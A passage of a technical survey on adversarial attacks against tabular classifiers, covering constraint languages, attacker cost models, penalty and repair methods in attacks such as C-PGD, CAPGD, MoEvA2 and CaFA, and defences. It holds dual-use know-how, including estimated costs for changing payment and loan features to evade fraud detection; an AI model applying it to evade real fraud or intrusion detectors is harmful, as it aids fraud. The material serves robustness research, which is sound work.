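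*Beyond the Convexity Assumption* (Stoian and Giunchiglia, 2025) removed this limit by allowing "or" between linear inequalities. The bounds 36 ≤ T ≤ 60 and the rule T ≤ 36 ∨ T ≥ 60 then allow only terms of 36 and 60. An "if … then" rule becomes an "or", as in the arithmetic grammar. One of the paper's rules for house sales requires a price above 400,000 dollars if the postcode is 98004 or 98005. For strict inequalities, the software replaces > 0 with ≥ ε, where ε is a very small number. The instalment formula multiplies features, so it still cannot be expressed unless the rate is fixed or comes from a short list.

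Their software adds a final layer to the generator that adjusts each row to satisfy the constraints. It builds this layer by eliminating one feature at a time and working out which conditions remain on the others. For example, if the number of mortgages M is at most O, and O is at most A, eliminating O leaves M ≤ A. If the formulas contain "or", the number of derived conditions can grow faster than any polynomial, but the elimination runs only once, before training. On average, generating 1,000 loans took 0.07 seconds without the layer, 0.14 seconds with it, and 1.54 seconds when invalid rows were discarded and redrawn instead.

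On the loan data, five standard generators broke at least one constraint in 7% to 70% of rows. With a layer that enforced only the linear constraints, they still broke at least one constraint from the full set in 3% to 82% of rows. With the new layer, they broke none. This result covers only rules that the language can express, so it doesn't establish that the generated instalments match the loan amount, rate and term.

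### The languages compared

Checking one complete row against one formula is quick in all of these languages. The slow steps discussed below are obtaining the constraints and searching for a valid row.

| Language | What it can express | What it cannot express | Who writes it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic grammar | arithmetic, "or", comparison with the original row | powers with a variable exponent, rules about other rows | an expert | the expert's time |
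| Valiant's clauses, k = 1 | some forbidden combinations of categories and bins | dependencies inside a bin, many rules about features with three or more values | a program, from the table | the number of clauses multiplies with each feature |
| Denial constraints | comparisons between two rows, across features | sums and products | a program or an expert | exponential in the number of predicates, then one formula per training row |
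| Denial constraints in CaFA | comparisons of the same feature in two rows | also direct comparisons such as O ≤ A | a program, from the table | as above, with far fewer predicates |
| Linear inequalities | O ≤ A, sums with fixed weights | "or", gaps between permitted values, products of features | an expert | polynomial search |
| Linear inequalities with "or" | also "if … then" rules and gaps | products of features | an expert | NP-hard search, possibly very many derived conditions |
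| Solver formulas | all of the above, products of features, quantifiers | variable exponents, unless the solver supports them | an expert, or a program that translates other constraints | from polynomial to undecidable, depending on the formula |

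## Hard and soft constraints

People who work on tabular attacks call a constraint "soft" for different reasons. Ben-Tov and colleagues use the word as database researchers do: every row in the training data satisfies a hard constraint, while a small share may violate a soft one. Dyrmishi and colleagues mention soft constraints among the goals that a search attack can add to its score, which concerns how the attack treats a constraint and not how many rows obey it. Other authors work with conditions that only describe what an attacker would prefer. Three questions are mixed up here:

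- Does the constraint hold for every genuine row, or only for most?
- Does the attack enforce it exactly, or only pay a penalty for breaking it?
- Does it say what is possible, or which changes are cheap and inconspicuous?

"Hard" and "soft" are clearest as answers to the question about genuine rows. For enforcement, "exact" and "penalized" are less confusing.

### Sorting some examples

The instalment formula must hold for every loan, up to rounding, but an attack's designer chooses how strictly to enforce it. C-PGD, a version of PGD that Simonetto and colleagues built in 2021, subtracts a penalty for broken constraints from the error it tries to raise, and repairs the constraints whose penalties it can't use. It can still end on a row that breaks constraints every genuine row satisfies. It found a valid row within the distance limit for 61.68% of the 4,000 loans and for none of the 389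 botnet rows. MoEvA2, the search attack from the same paper, also uses penalties to guide its search, but it accepts a row only if the total penalty is zero.

CaFA's mining program keeps a constraint even if up to 1% of the training rows violate it, because otherwise one mistyped record could eliminate a useful rule. The solver, however, has to satisfy every constraint in the set, so an altered row must obey rules that some genuine rows break. Ben-Tov and colleagues suggest that a later version could require most of the constraints instead of all.

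The paper also states the 1% limit in two ways, once as a share of rows and once as a share of pairs of rows. If every row conflicts with 1% of the others, only 1% of pairs break the rule, but every row is involved in a conflict.

A hand-written rule for the bank marketing data requires students to be single and at most 35 years old. A married student of 40 would break it, which is unusual but possible. Ben-Tov and colleagues use the rule to test the mined constraints and report that 99.8% of rows satisfy it. This figure overstates how well the rule fits students, because everyone who isn't a student satisfies it automatically. If 2% of the bank's clients are students, the 0.2% of rows that break the rule are 10% of the students.

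Another of the handwritten rules says that administrative staff have a secondary education, and its reported rate is 100.0%, which is surprising for a rule about people. A clerk with a degree could still come to the bank, so a rule can hold for every row in a table even when breaking it is possible. If a condition really is necessary, every correctly recorded row meets it.

The limit ε restricts how far an altered row can be from its original, so the share of genuine rows that satisfy it is undefined. PGD enforces the limit exactly, although Simonetto and colleagues justify it by a preference for imperceptible changes.

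| Condition | Genuine rows that satisfy it | Enforcement | What it expresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instalment formula | all, up to rounding | penalized in MoEvA2's search, exact in its final check | what is possible |
| A constraint mined by CaFA | about 99% or more | exact, by a solver | a pattern in the data, which may or may not be necessary |
| Students are single and at most 35 | 99.8% | exact, if someone adds it to a solver or a filter | what is usual |
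| Change of at most ε | not applicable | exact in PGD | what the attacker prefers |
| Rule in a deployed filter | depends on the rule | exact, by the system under attack | what the system accepts |

### Prices for changes

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that attacks on tabular data should be limited mainly by cost. Distance is a poor measure of cost. A fraudster who raises a transaction from 200 to 2,000 dollars and still evades detection profits from the change even though it is large. Distance also doesn't establish whether switching from an Android phone to an iPhone is a small change, although the switch has a price.

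They replace the limit ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε, where x′ is the altered row, with

c(x, x′) ≤ ε

The attacker's total cost is c, and ε is a budget, for example in dollars. In the experiments, c is the sum of the costs for each changed feature. Raising a value can cost more than lowering it, which an ordinary distance doesn't allow. A separate set, F(x, y), contains the rows that the attacker can produce within the domain's constraints.

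For card payments and home-loan applications, they estimated costs like these, some of them from darknet prices:

| Change | Assumed cost |
|---|---|
| Device used for a payment | $0.10 |
| Email domain | $0.20 |
| Type of payment card | $20 |
| Weekday or hour of a loan application | $0.10 |
| Phone number | $10 |
| Car ownership, transferred until the loan is approved | $100 |
| Income | $1 for each extra dollar |

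With a $10 budget, the attack succeeded on 45.32% of payments that the models had classified correctly, averaged over three models. That budget doesn't cover a new card, so the attacker could change only the device and the email domain, for 30 cents at most. A $30 budget raised the success rate to 56.57%.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker gains. Kireev and colleagues define an attack's utility as its gain minus its cost, u = g − c, and assume that the attacker proceeds only if u is at least some margin τ. For a payment, the gain is the transaction amount. Changing all three payment features costs $20.30, which leaves $179.70 from a $200 fraud but loses $5.30 on a $15 one. If the attack doesn't change the gain, requiring u ≥ τ limits the cost of changing row x to g(x) − τ. The attacker can also subtract the expected loss from being caught, which measures conspicuousness in money.

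These prices are assumptions about a particular system. This scheme charges the attacker a dollar for each dollar of income, but overstating income may cost nothing. Kireev and colleagues point out that a defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs, because a model that resists an attacker with the estimated costs also resists anyone whose costs are higher. If the estimate is too high, the model may not resist real attackers.

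Ben-Tov and colleagues object that somebody has to set such penalties again for every domain, so CaFA uses a generic substitute. It strictly caps how far each ordered feature can move, and it tries to change few features by rerunning the attack and freezing the least useful feature each time. Freezing features cut the number of changed features by up to half. Changing fewer features also made more of the altered rows valid, even when the attack had no access to the mined constraints, presumably because the original rows had satisfied them.

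Weights are a third option. Teuffenbach, Piatkowska and Smith (2020), in *Subverting Network Intrusion Detection*, build the difficulty of changing each feature into the function that their attack optimizes, and they define a measure of attack cost for judging a network's robustness. An analyst can apply the same idea to groups of features. In network traffic, for instance, the sizes of the attacker's own packets might get a weight of 1 and the timing of the server's replies a weight of 10. The attack would then minimize

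model's score for "malicious" + λ · (1 · size of change in group 1 + 10 · size of change in group 2)

The weights steer the attack towards easy changes, but they have no unit, so a score of 3.2 for an evasion is less useful to a bank than a cost of 30 cents.

### Transformation graphs

*Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees* (Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues, 2018) represents possibility and cost separately in one transformation graph. Each node is a row that the attacker can produce, and each arrow is a change the attacker can make, labelled with its cost. A row is feasible if a path leads to it from the original row, and its cost is the total along the lowest-cost path. The graph omits impossible changes but includes possible ones, however high their cost.

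One experiment tested this on a detector of automated Twitter accounts. Online services charged about 2 dollars to write a tweet or a reply, and about 2.5 cents for a like or a retweet. The attacker could buy these but not remove existing ones, so the arrows only led to higher counts. The detector groups each count into buckets, or ranges of values, and an arrow costs as much as it takes to reach the bottom of the next bucket. If an account has 100 replies and the next bucket starts at 112, the arrow costs 12 × 2 = 24 dollars.

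The search found a way to pass as human for 70% of the bot accounts, at an average cost of $35.70 and a maximum of $281.60. If the attacker wanted the model to be at least 75% confident that an account was human, only 19% of accounts had a solution. These are minimum costs, so no attacker limited to the same changes and prices could do it for less.

The result depends on which arrows the designer draws. The features include both the number of tweets and the average likes per tweet. If an account with 100 tweets and an average of 2 likes posts 10 more that nobody likes, its average falls to 1.82. An arrow that changes only the number of tweets leaves the average at 2, so it can produce a row that no account would have.

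Equalities cause a more obvious problem. Kireev and colleagues also search a graph, and each arrow in it changes one feature. In a loan table, an arrow that raised the loan from 10,000 to 10,100 but left the instalment at 332.14 would lead to an impossible loan, so the graph couldn't include it. No path would then reach the valid loan of 10,100 at 335.46 unless the designer added an arrow that changes both features at once. Kireev and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving out features that depend on each other, so only types and simple bounds define the feasible set in their experiments.

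### Whether cost belongs in Ω

There are good reasons to keep the limit on the change outside Ω, although Pierazzi and colleagues put it inside. Ω describes the domain, which is the same for every attacker, while costs vary by attacker and over time. If the price of stolen cards falls from 20 dollars to 5, the set of possible payments doesn't change. If Ω included a budget of 30 dollars, a payment that costs the attacker 31 dollars would be "invalid", just like a loan that can't exist. Keeping the budget separate also lets a tester raise it step by step and plot the success rate against it without changing what "valid" means.

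Another danger of a single weighted score is that a large gain in one term can outweigh a violation in another. Suppose an attack maximizes the rise in the model's error minus λ times the penalty. The impossible 60-month loan has an instalment 109.70 too high. If the instalment column runs from 15 to 1,500, the penalty is about 0.074 after rescaling. If this loan raises the error by 2.0 and the best valid loan raises it by 0.5, the attack selects the impossible loan unless λ exceeds about 20. The λ required would differ for another row.

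The argument for a single objective is that real attackers make trade-offs. Someone planning a fraud wouldn't accept a cost of 29 dollars but rule out 31, and would spend more for a bigger transaction. A fixed budget for all rows ignores this, which can weaken a defence. Kireev and colleagues trained models on rows altered within a fixed budget. On the home-loan data, training with a budget of 4,000 dollars left a profit-seeking attacker better off than before the training. Training with budgets that depended on the attacker's gain reduced the attacker's profit.

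The line between impossible and expensive changes is also less clear than Ω implies. In the table of prices above, changing car ownership costs 100 dollars, though many people would mark it as immutable in a loan application. Forbidding the change would exclude a cheap attack that an analysis could find if the change had a price instead.

That is a strong argument for assigning costs to changes the attacker can make, but it doesn't apply to the instalment formula, since no payment makes an inconsistent loan consistent. The formulation by Kireev and colleagues respects this difference by weighing gain against cost only for rows inside the feasible set. It seems the best of the approaches described here, provided that the feasible set includes the relation constraints their experiments left out. The features treated as immutable then need to be checked one by one, to separate those nobody can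 change from those that are only inconvenient to change.

### Constraints as an input filter

A system can also check the constraints itself and reject rows that break them, as the monitor in the 2023 paper by Simonetto and colleagues does. An attacker who sees only a rejection can't tell whether it came from the model or the monitor.

Such a filter works well against attacks designed for images but does much less against attacks designed for tables. Sheatsley and colleagues found that up to 82% of the rows PGD produced violated the constraints they learned. Ben-Tov and colleagues learned clauses of the same kind for the phishing data and ran attacks without access to them. Only 3.3% of PGD's rows satisfied the clauses, but 77.7% of CaFA's rows satisfied them and fooled the model. With access to the clauses, CaFA reached 87.6%. These clauses are permissive, so a stricter filter might stop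 more.

Filtering inputs by hard constraints adds little when the system computes the checked values itself, as a lender can do with the instalment. It is useful when, for example, a lender accepts complete rows from a broker's software, because an attacker can then send an instalment that is inconsistent with the rest of the row.

Without a filter, the lender's model would score the impossible loan like any other. Simonetto and colleagues assumed in 2021 that an attacker can submit only rows that satisfy Ω. Dyrmishi and colleagues note that TabularBench discards invalid rows when it scores an attack. Neither the assumption nor the scoring rule protects a deployed system. If a lender accepts whole rows unchecked, results on valid rows understate the danger, and the first remedy is to add a validity check.

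Soft constraints are a poor basis for automatic rejection. Suppose a bank receives 100,000 applications, 100 of which are altered, and rejects every row that breaks the rule about students. Even if it caught all 100, it would also turn away about 200 genuine customers, most likely older or married students. Each soft rule the bank added would increase that number. Soft rules are better used to choose which applications a person should read. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a reported income that doesn't fit the applicant's employment or declared expenses, which could prompt a closer look. The applicant may have an explanation that the table has no column for, such as a recent inheritance.

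## Turning a constraint into a penalty, a repair or a solver call

A formula in Ω is either true or false for a given row, and knowing only that it is false doesn't help an attack improve the row. An instalment that is off by one cent and one that is off by 300 both break the instalment formula, although the first is nearly valid. To deal with this, attack algorithms replace the formula with a penalty that shrinks as the row gets closer to satisfying it, repair the row by overwriting a feature with the value the formula implies, or pass the formulas to a solver. Several attacks combine these methods.

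### The translation table

In 2021 Simonetto and colleagues gave a rule for turning each construct of their grammar into a penalty. The table below applies these rules to a loan with two errors. Its instalment is 332.14, which is wrong for 10,000 at 1% a month over 60 months, and the borrower has 22 open accounts out of a total of 20. The term abs(a − b) is the absolute difference between a and b, and τ is a very small positive number.

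| Formula | Penalty | Example |
|---|---|---|
| a ≤ b | max(0, a − b) | 22 open accounts out of 20: 2 |
| a = b | abs(a − b) | instalment of 332.14 where the formula gives 222.44: 109.70 |
| a < b | max(0, a − b + τ) | a = 20 and b = 20: τ |
| f ∈ {c₁, …, cₖ} | the smallest abs(f − cᵢ) | a term of 40 months, where 36 and 60 are allowed: 4 |
| ω₁ ∧ ω₂ | the sum of the two penalties | the account rule and the instalment formula: 111.70 |
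| ω₁ ∨ ω₂ | the smaller of the two penalties | the account rule or the instalment formula: 2 |

For ≥ and >, the two sides swap places. The penalty of the whole constraint set is the sum of its formulas' penalties, so max(0, a − b) needs the zero. A borrower with 8 open accounts out of 20 satisfies the account rule, but without the zero that rule would add −12 to the sum and could cancel an instalment error of 12.

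### Why a penalty of zero means a valid row

No penalty in the table can be negative. The penalty max(0, a − b) is zero exactly when a is at most b, and abs(a − b) is zero exactly when a equals b. The minimum of abs(f − v) over the listed values v is zero exactly when f equals one of them.

Suppose the penalties of ω₁ and ω₂ are nonnegative and each is zero exactly when its formula holds. Then their sum is zero exactly when both formulas hold, and their minimum is zero exactly when at least one holds. Every formula consists of comparisons joined by "and" and "or", so the argument covers any depth of nesting.

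Strict inequalities are the exception. Without τ, the penalty for a < b would be zero at a = b, where the formula is false. With τ, it is zero only when a is at most b − τ, so it rejects valid rows where a lies between b − τ and b. This hardly matters for a continuous feature, but it can for a count rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If the number of slashes in a URL runs from 0 to 40, one slash becomes 0.025 after rescaling, and with τ = 0.05 the rule b > 0 would reject every URL with exactly one slash.

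A tiny τ causes a different problem. Take a URL that contains "http" once and has no slash. Under the rule a ≤ 0 ∨ b > 0, its penalty is the smaller of 1 and τ. If τ is a millionth, the penalty is almost zero, and a check with a tolerance larger than τ accepts the row. For whole numbers, b ≥ 1 is better because it gives a penalty of 1.

The table has no row for ≠, so a ≠ b is written as a < b ∨ a > b, and the two strict penalties combine into max(0, τ − abs(a − b)). This penalty equals τ when a = b and falls to zero once the values differ by τ or more, so the translation also rejects unequal values that are less than τ apart.

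### Units and weights

In the example above, the instalment accounts for 98% of the total penalty of 111.70, only because amounts of money are larger numbers than counts of accounts. An attack that ranks rows by total penalty would rank a borrower with 22 open accounts out of 20 ahead of a loan whose instalment is off by 3.00. The way the formula is written also affects the result, even though the four versions below all reject the same impossible loan.

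| Version of the instalment formula | Penalty |
|---|---|
| instalment equals the expression | 109.70 |
| the same, with money in cents | 10,970 |
| logarithmic version | 0.239 |
| separate cases for 36 and 60 months | 24.00 |

In the version with separate cases, the 36-month case has a term that is 24 months off and an instalment that is correct to within a cent. The 60-month case has the right term and an instalment that is 109.70 off. The smaller penalty is 24, and reducing it pushes the term back to 36 months, which undoes the attacker's change. Dividing each difference by its feature's range (24 months for the term, and 1,485 for an instalment between 15 and 1,500) makes the penalties 1 and 0.074. Reducing the smaller one then pushes the instalment down to 222.44 and keeps the new term.

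Scaling a penalty by a positive weight, for example by dividing it by a range, doesn't change whether it is zero. Weights therefore affect how an attack reaches valid rows, but not which rows are valid. With a tolerance, weights can also change which rows count as valid, because an error of 0.01 may mean one cent or 1% of a column's range.

For a gradient attack, the slope of a penalty matters more than its size. The slope of abs(a − b) is the same whether a and b differ by 109.70 or 0.01. If the formula uses money but the attack works on columns scaled from 0 to 1, moving the instalment column from 0 to 1 changes the instalment by 1,485. The penalty's slope is then 1,485, while the model's error may change by only a few units over the same range. The penalty alone determines which way the amount and the instalment move, and the model affects only the movement of features outside the formula.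 MoEvA2 avoids part of this problem by scoring misclassification, distance and total penalty as separate objectives, but it still adds all the constraints into one sum.

### DL2 and other translations

Researchers who train neural networks to obey logical rules need the same kind of translation. *DL2* (Fischer, Balunović and colleagues, 2019) turns a logical constraint into a loss, which standard gradient methods can reduce by adjusting the network or by searching for an input that satisfies the constraint. *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) sets out DL2's translation rules, which treat ≤ and "and" exactly as Simonetto and colleagues do but differ on three constructs.

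| Formula | Simonetto and colleagues | DL2 |
|---|---|---|
| ω₁ ∨ ω₂ | the smaller penalty | the product of the penalties |
| a ≠ b | no rule | a constant ξ if a = b, otherwise 0 |
| a < b | max(0, a − b + τ) | the penalty for a ≤ b plus the penalty for a ≠ b |

DL2's penalty for a < b is zero exactly when a is less than b, so it rejects no valid rows. However, the penalty jumps at a = b, and its slope there gives no direction. This would hurt a gradient attack more than a search.

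A product is zero exactly when at least one factor is, so the product DL2 uses for "or" is as correct as the minimum. It also removes the problem with months and money, because changing the unit of one case multiplies the whole product by a constant without changing the balance between the two pulls. But a product of many factors can overflow. If the permitted numbers of accounts, 0 to 90, were written as an "or" of 91 equalities, 8.5 accounts would have a penalty of about 10¹²⁶, above the single-precision limit of about 3.4 × 10³⁸, whereas the minimum would be 0.5.

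Negation is difficult in both schemes. Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2023) point out in *Logic of Differentiable Logics* that DL2's range, from zero to infinity, severely restricts how it can translate negation. A borrower with 8 open accounts out of 20 and one with 19 both have a penalty of zero under O ≤ A, so the penalty doesn't show how far each is from breaking the rule. The translation therefore has to push negation inwards first, rewriting "not (O ≤ A)" as O > A. Logics with both negative and positive values preserve this distance.

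Fuzzy logics use truth values from 0 to 1, and some define "and" as the minimum of the values it joins. A penalty built the same way would count only the worst violation. In the example, cutting the open accounts from 22 to 20 would then not lower the penalty until the instalment was almost right, whereas the sum falls with progress on either constraint.

### What C-PGD achieved

At each iteration, C-PGD changes every mutable feature by the same small amount, in whichever direction raises the model's error minus the penalties. Simonetto and colleagues tested it on neural networks for the loan and botnet tables. The table below gives their results as percentages of the attacked rows, where a row counts as valid only if it also stays within the distance limit.

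| Attack | Loans: valid | Loans: misclassified | Loans: both | Botnet: valid | Botnet: misclassified | Botnet: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.00 | 22.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100.00 | 0.00 |
| PGD, then a solver | 2.43 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| C-PGD | 61.68 | 22.03 | 9.85 | 0.00 | 17.57 | 0.00 |

C-PGD achieved both validity and misclassification on 9.85% of the loans. If the two were independent, the rate would have been about 13.6%, so they seem to conflict slightly. Doubling the iterations from 1,000 to 2,000 raised the joint rate to only 10.75% on the loans, and it stayed at zero on the botnet table.

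Simonetto and colleagues attribute the failure on the botnet table to its 360 constraints. Each constraint adds a penalty term to the objective that C-PGD maximizes, and the gradients of these terms point in different and sometimes opposite directions. The share of misclassified rows fell from 100% with PGD to 17.57% with C-PGD, which fits this explanation, because the penalties evidently overwhelmed much of the gradient from the model.

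Equal steps also make it hard to satisfy an equality. Suppose a column must equal the sum of two others and is 0.005 too high. With a step of 0.01, the attack lowers the total by 0.01 and raises both parts by 0.01, so the total is now 0.025 too low. The row can converge only if the step shrinks, so C-PGD divides its step by 10 at regular intervals.

In 2024 Simonetto and colleagues also blamed C-PGD's design, because it follows a fixed step schedule, does not adjust to progress, never checks between iterations that the row is still valid, and starts from a single point. Their attack, CAPGD, halves its step when progress stalls, adds momentum, and starts from both the original row and a random one nearby. It did far better than C-PGD on the loan, phishing and patient tables but failed to fool any of the five networks trained on the botnet table. This supports the explanation based on the number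 of constraints, or at least suggests that something about the botnet table defeats gradient attacks in general.

In the 2024 comparison, C-PGD didn't lower the accuracy of any of the five loan networks. It ran for only ten iterations, compared with 1,000 in the main 2021 experiment. With ten iterations and a limit of 0.5, the published schedule gives steps of 0.05, 0.005, 0.0005 and so on, so nearly all the movement happens in the first step.

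Ben-Tov and colleagues also ran C-PGD, with a weight of 0.1 on the penalties and a very loose distance limit. On their phishing table it fooled the model on 99.4% of rows, but only 3.7% of rows were valid. The 2021 results on loans had far more valid rows than misclassified ones. The tables, constraints and limits all differ, so the weight can't explain the whole difference, but the two results show that the same formula can strongly favour either misclassification or validity.

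### Repairing a row

C-PGD uses a penalty's slope only if the penalty is convex, meaning roughly that going downhill from any point leads to a lowest point. The penalty for T ∈ {36, 60} isn't convex because it peaks at 48 months, between the two allowed values. Its slope pushes a term of 47 months towards 36 and a term of 49 months towards 60, regardless of the rest of the row. C-PGD handles such constraints with a repair function instead.

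CAPGD's repair overwrites f with the value of ψ in every constraint of the form f = ψ. In an example from the TabularBench documentation, feature 0 must equal feature 1 plus feature 2, so repair turns the row (0, 1, 2) into (3, 1, 2). If an attack raises the loan in the earlier example to 10,100, with a term of 36 months, repair sets the instalment to 335.46.

When one derived feature depends on another, the order of repairs matters. Suppose the table also has the ratio of the instalment to the borrower's monthly income of 3,000. The program should recompute the instalment first and then the ratio, which becomes 335.46 / 3,000 = 0.1118. If it recomputes the ratio first, it uses the old instalment and gets 0.1107, which doesn't match the new instalment. The program can either sort the formulas so that each one comes after those it depends on, or repeat the repairs until nothing changes. Neither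 method works reliably on circular definitions, such as an amount defined from the instalment and an instalment defined from the amount. Repair can then undo the attacker's change.

Repair matters only where such equalities exist. Simonetto and colleagues ran CAPGD with and without repair and measured accuracy under attack, counting every invalid row as correctly classified. On the loan table, repair lowered the accuracy of a TabNet network from 30.4% to 6.3%, and that of the network that was easiest to fool from 5.3% to 0.2%. On the phishing and patient tables, repair made no real difference, presumably because few of their constraints have the form f = ψ.

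Repair comes after the gradient step, so the step doesn't account for the changes repair will make. Suppose the model's error rises by 0.3 for every extra 1,000 borrowed and falls by 0.02 for every extra 1.00 of instalment. If the attack raises the amount borrowed by 1,000, repair then raises the instalment by 33.21, which lowers the error by 0.66, so the error falls by 0.36 overall. CAPGD keeps the best row found so far, so a bad step like this wastes an iteration but doesn't spoil the result. An attack could avoid such steps by treating the instalment as a function of the amount when it computes the gradient.

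### Repair before or after the distance limit

Both attacks also have to keep the row within ε of the original, so they clip any row that leaves the ε-ball back to its edge. In the 2021 paper, C-PGD repairs the row before clipping it, while CAPGD clips first. The condition enforced last is satisfied, but enforcing it can break the other.

For example, suppose the attacker can change both the amount and the rate of the 36-month loan of 10,000. Amounts run from 1,000 to 35,000, monthly rates from 0.5% to 2.5%, and instalments from 15 to 1,500. The limit is 0.2. The attack tries to change the loan to 15,100 at 1.3%.

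| Order | Amount | Monthly rate | Instalment in the row | Instalment by the formula | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair, then clip | 14,084 | 1.240% | 488.90 | 487.42 | 0.200 |
| Clip, then repair | 14,808 | 1.283% | 516.20 | 516.20 | 0.235 |

Repairing first leaves the instalment 1.48 too high. Clipping first gives a consistent loan, but the new instalment adds to the distance and puts the loan outside the ball. The CAPGD evaluation tests validity, misclassification and distance together at the end, so this row would count as a failed attack.

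Clipping a repaired row does not break linear constraints, such as the instalment formula with a fixed rate and term. Under Euclidean distance, the clipped row lies on the line between the original and repaired rows, which both satisfy the constraints. FENCE, the attack on network traffic described earlier, avoids the conflict between clipping and repair by halving its step and updating the dependent features again until the row is within the distance limit.

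It isn't clear which order C-PGD's code used, because the 2024 paper describes C-PGD with clipping first. Djilani and colleagues also present CAPGD with repair as the last step.

### Projection with a solver

An attack can pass a misclassified but invalid row to a solver instead of adjusting one feature at a time. The solver looks for a nearby row that satisfies all the constraints. Simonetto and colleagues did this with PGD as the attack and Gurobi, a commercial optimization program, as the solver. No row was both valid and misclassified, as the results table above shows.

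The attack failed on the two tables for different reasons. On the botnet data the solver always found a valid row, but the model classified every one correctly. The solver's task didn't include the model, so it could undo the changes that had caused the error. On the loans it found a valid row in only 2.43% of cases, although one always existed within the limit, since the original loan satisfies every constraint and is at distance zero. Simonetto and colleagues write that the solver sometimes couldn't find an optimal solution. The instalment formula and the table's other non-linear constraints are the likely causes.

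CaFA takes more care to keep the changes that fooled the model. It starts from rows that already respect types and bounds, and then projects them onto the mined denial constraints:

1. For each feature, count how many constraints its current value satisfies without help from other features.
2. Free the features with the lowest counts and hold the others at their current values.
3. Ask the solver Z3 for values of the freed features that satisfy every constraint, the feature types and the limit on the change.
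4. Repeat with more or fewer freed features, using binary search between none and half of them, to find the smallest number that works.

The count is useful because each of these constraints is an "or", so one true condition satisfies it. A value that already satisfies many constraints is worth keeping. Binary search works because the ranking stays the same. If Z3 can find a solution with three freed features, it can also find one with four by leaving the fourth unchanged. The bank table has 11 features, so a few solver calls are enough.

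Ben-Tov and colleagues measured the effect of the projection on an ordinary neural network with three tabular datasets. CaFA's own starting attack here is the version that also freezes the least useful features. Each cell gives the percentage before and after the solver runs.

| Table | Starting attack | Valid | Misclassified | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | PGD | 0.3 → 6.5 | 100 → 95.8 | 0.3 → 2.3 |
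| Phishing | CaFA's own | 49.6 → 93.3 | 94.0 → 63.5 | 47.4 → 58.5 |
| Bank | PGD | 4.9 → 48.5 | 100 → 30.9 | 4.9 → 14.1 |
| Bank | CaFA's own | 16.2 → 66.4 | 78.1 → 44.7 | 16.0 → 27.3 |
| Adult | PGD | 3.5 → 21.2 | 100 → 65.1 | 3.5 → 8.5 |
| Adult | CaFA's own | 20.8 → 61.7 | 87.5 → 65.2 | 20.4 → 32.4 |

The solver made more rows valid in every case. Some rows were no longer misclassified afterwards, but there was a net gain each time. Some rows stayed invalid because the solver could free at most half of the features.

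Here PGD followed by a solver succeeded on some rows, unlike in the 2021 experiment. Both steps were easier because the mined constraints set limits instead of exact values and PGD had a much looser distance limit. The starting attack still mattered more than the solver, since CaFA's own attack had a higher joint rate before projection than PGD had after it on all three tables. Ben-Tov and colleagues suggest that future projections could account for misclassification, which would directly address the failure on the botnet data.

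Djilani and colleagues write that they left CaFA out of their tests because its reliance on the mining program FastADC means it can't be applied to tables with too many constraints. Their objection is to mining, so if a table has handwritten formulas, an attacker could skip FastADC and give the formulas to Z3, though Z3 might struggle with the non-linear ones, as Gurobi did.

### Engineered constraints as a defence

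If constraints make attacks harder, a defender can add more. The yes/no columns from the section on the grammar each record whether exactly one of two features is at or above its average. Their values jump between 0 and 1, so penalties on them give a gradient attack no slope to follow. With these columns added, C-PGD's success rate on the loans fell from 9.85% to zero. MoEvA2 kept most of its success against the loan network but lost all of it against the botnet network.

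The number of columns helps to explain these results. Simonetto and colleagues added a column for every pair of the most important mutable features, using as many features as they could while keeping the number of pairs below a quarter of the number of columns. This gives 5 features and 10 pairs for the loans, and 19 features and 171 pairs for the botnet table.

If one of the 19 botnet features crosses its average and the others don't, all 18 of its columns change. If these columns count towards the distance, the row moves by √18, or about 4.24, which exceeds this table's limit of 4. Any larger group of crossings, short of all 19 at once, changes at least as many columns. The defence would then amount to a ban on crossing any of the 19 averages, and raising the limit to 4.3 would lift part of the ban. The loan limit rules out the same crossings, but the attacker can still change features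 that don't cross an average, which may be why MoEvA2 did much better on the loan data.

The new columns also have exactly the form f = ψ, so an attack that repairs rows could fill in the correct values, and the distance limit would be the only remaining obstacle. C-PGD has a repair step, but if it clips the row afterwards, as in the printed algorithm, clipping would turn a column that repair had set to 1 into a fraction and break the constraint again. That may be why C-PGD failed on every loan.

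Results for random forests, which have no gradients, are more mixed. The table below shows MoEvA2's success rates in percent. Adversarial retraining means training the model again with successful attack rows added to the data.

| Defence | Loans | Botnet | Malware | Phishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.51 | 5.41 | 39.30 | 31.89 |
| Engineered constraints | 19.73 | 6.63 | 28.52 | 20.99 |
| Adversarial retraining | 3.90 | 4.67 | 37.69 | 22.14 |
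| Both | 0.77 | 4.67 | 28.98 | 15.94 |

Retraining worked much better than the extra constraints on the loan table, but the extra constraints provided most of the protection on the malware table. On the botnet table, the extra constraints slightly raised the attack's success. Against attackers who learn constraints from data, Ben-Tov and colleagues propose a variant that adds features computed by arithmetic too complicated for denial constraints to express, so that mining can't find the rule. An attacker who obtains the formula could still repair the feature.

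## How a row is checked against its constraints

Attacks that use penalties, repairs or a solver usually return a list of scaled decimals. A checker has to convert that list back into a loan record before it tests any formula, and the order of its steps can determine whether the attack counts as a success.

### The steps

1. Undo the scaling, using the minimum and maximum of each column in the training data.
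2. Replace each one-hot block with a single category, the one whose column has the largest value.
3. Round the whole-number features.
4. Copy the original values of the immutable features into the row.
5. Recompute any feature that the system under attack would compute itself, such as the instalment.
6. Scale and encode the finished row again, get the model's prediction for it, and measure its distance from the original.
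7. Work out the deviation from each formula, in original units.
8. Compare each deviation with the tolerance for that formula.
9. Count the row as valid if every formula passes.

Suppose an attack alters the 36-month loan of 10,000 at 1% a month and also changes the number of open accounts, a feature outside the attacker's control.

| Feature | Attack's output | After undoing the scaling | Finished row |
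|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 0.2676 | 10,098.40 | 10,098 |
| Monthly rate | 0.25 | 1% | 1% |
| Term | 0 | 36 | 36 |
| Instalment | 0.2157652 | 335.41 | 335.40 |
| Open accounts | 0.0923 | 8.31 | 8 |

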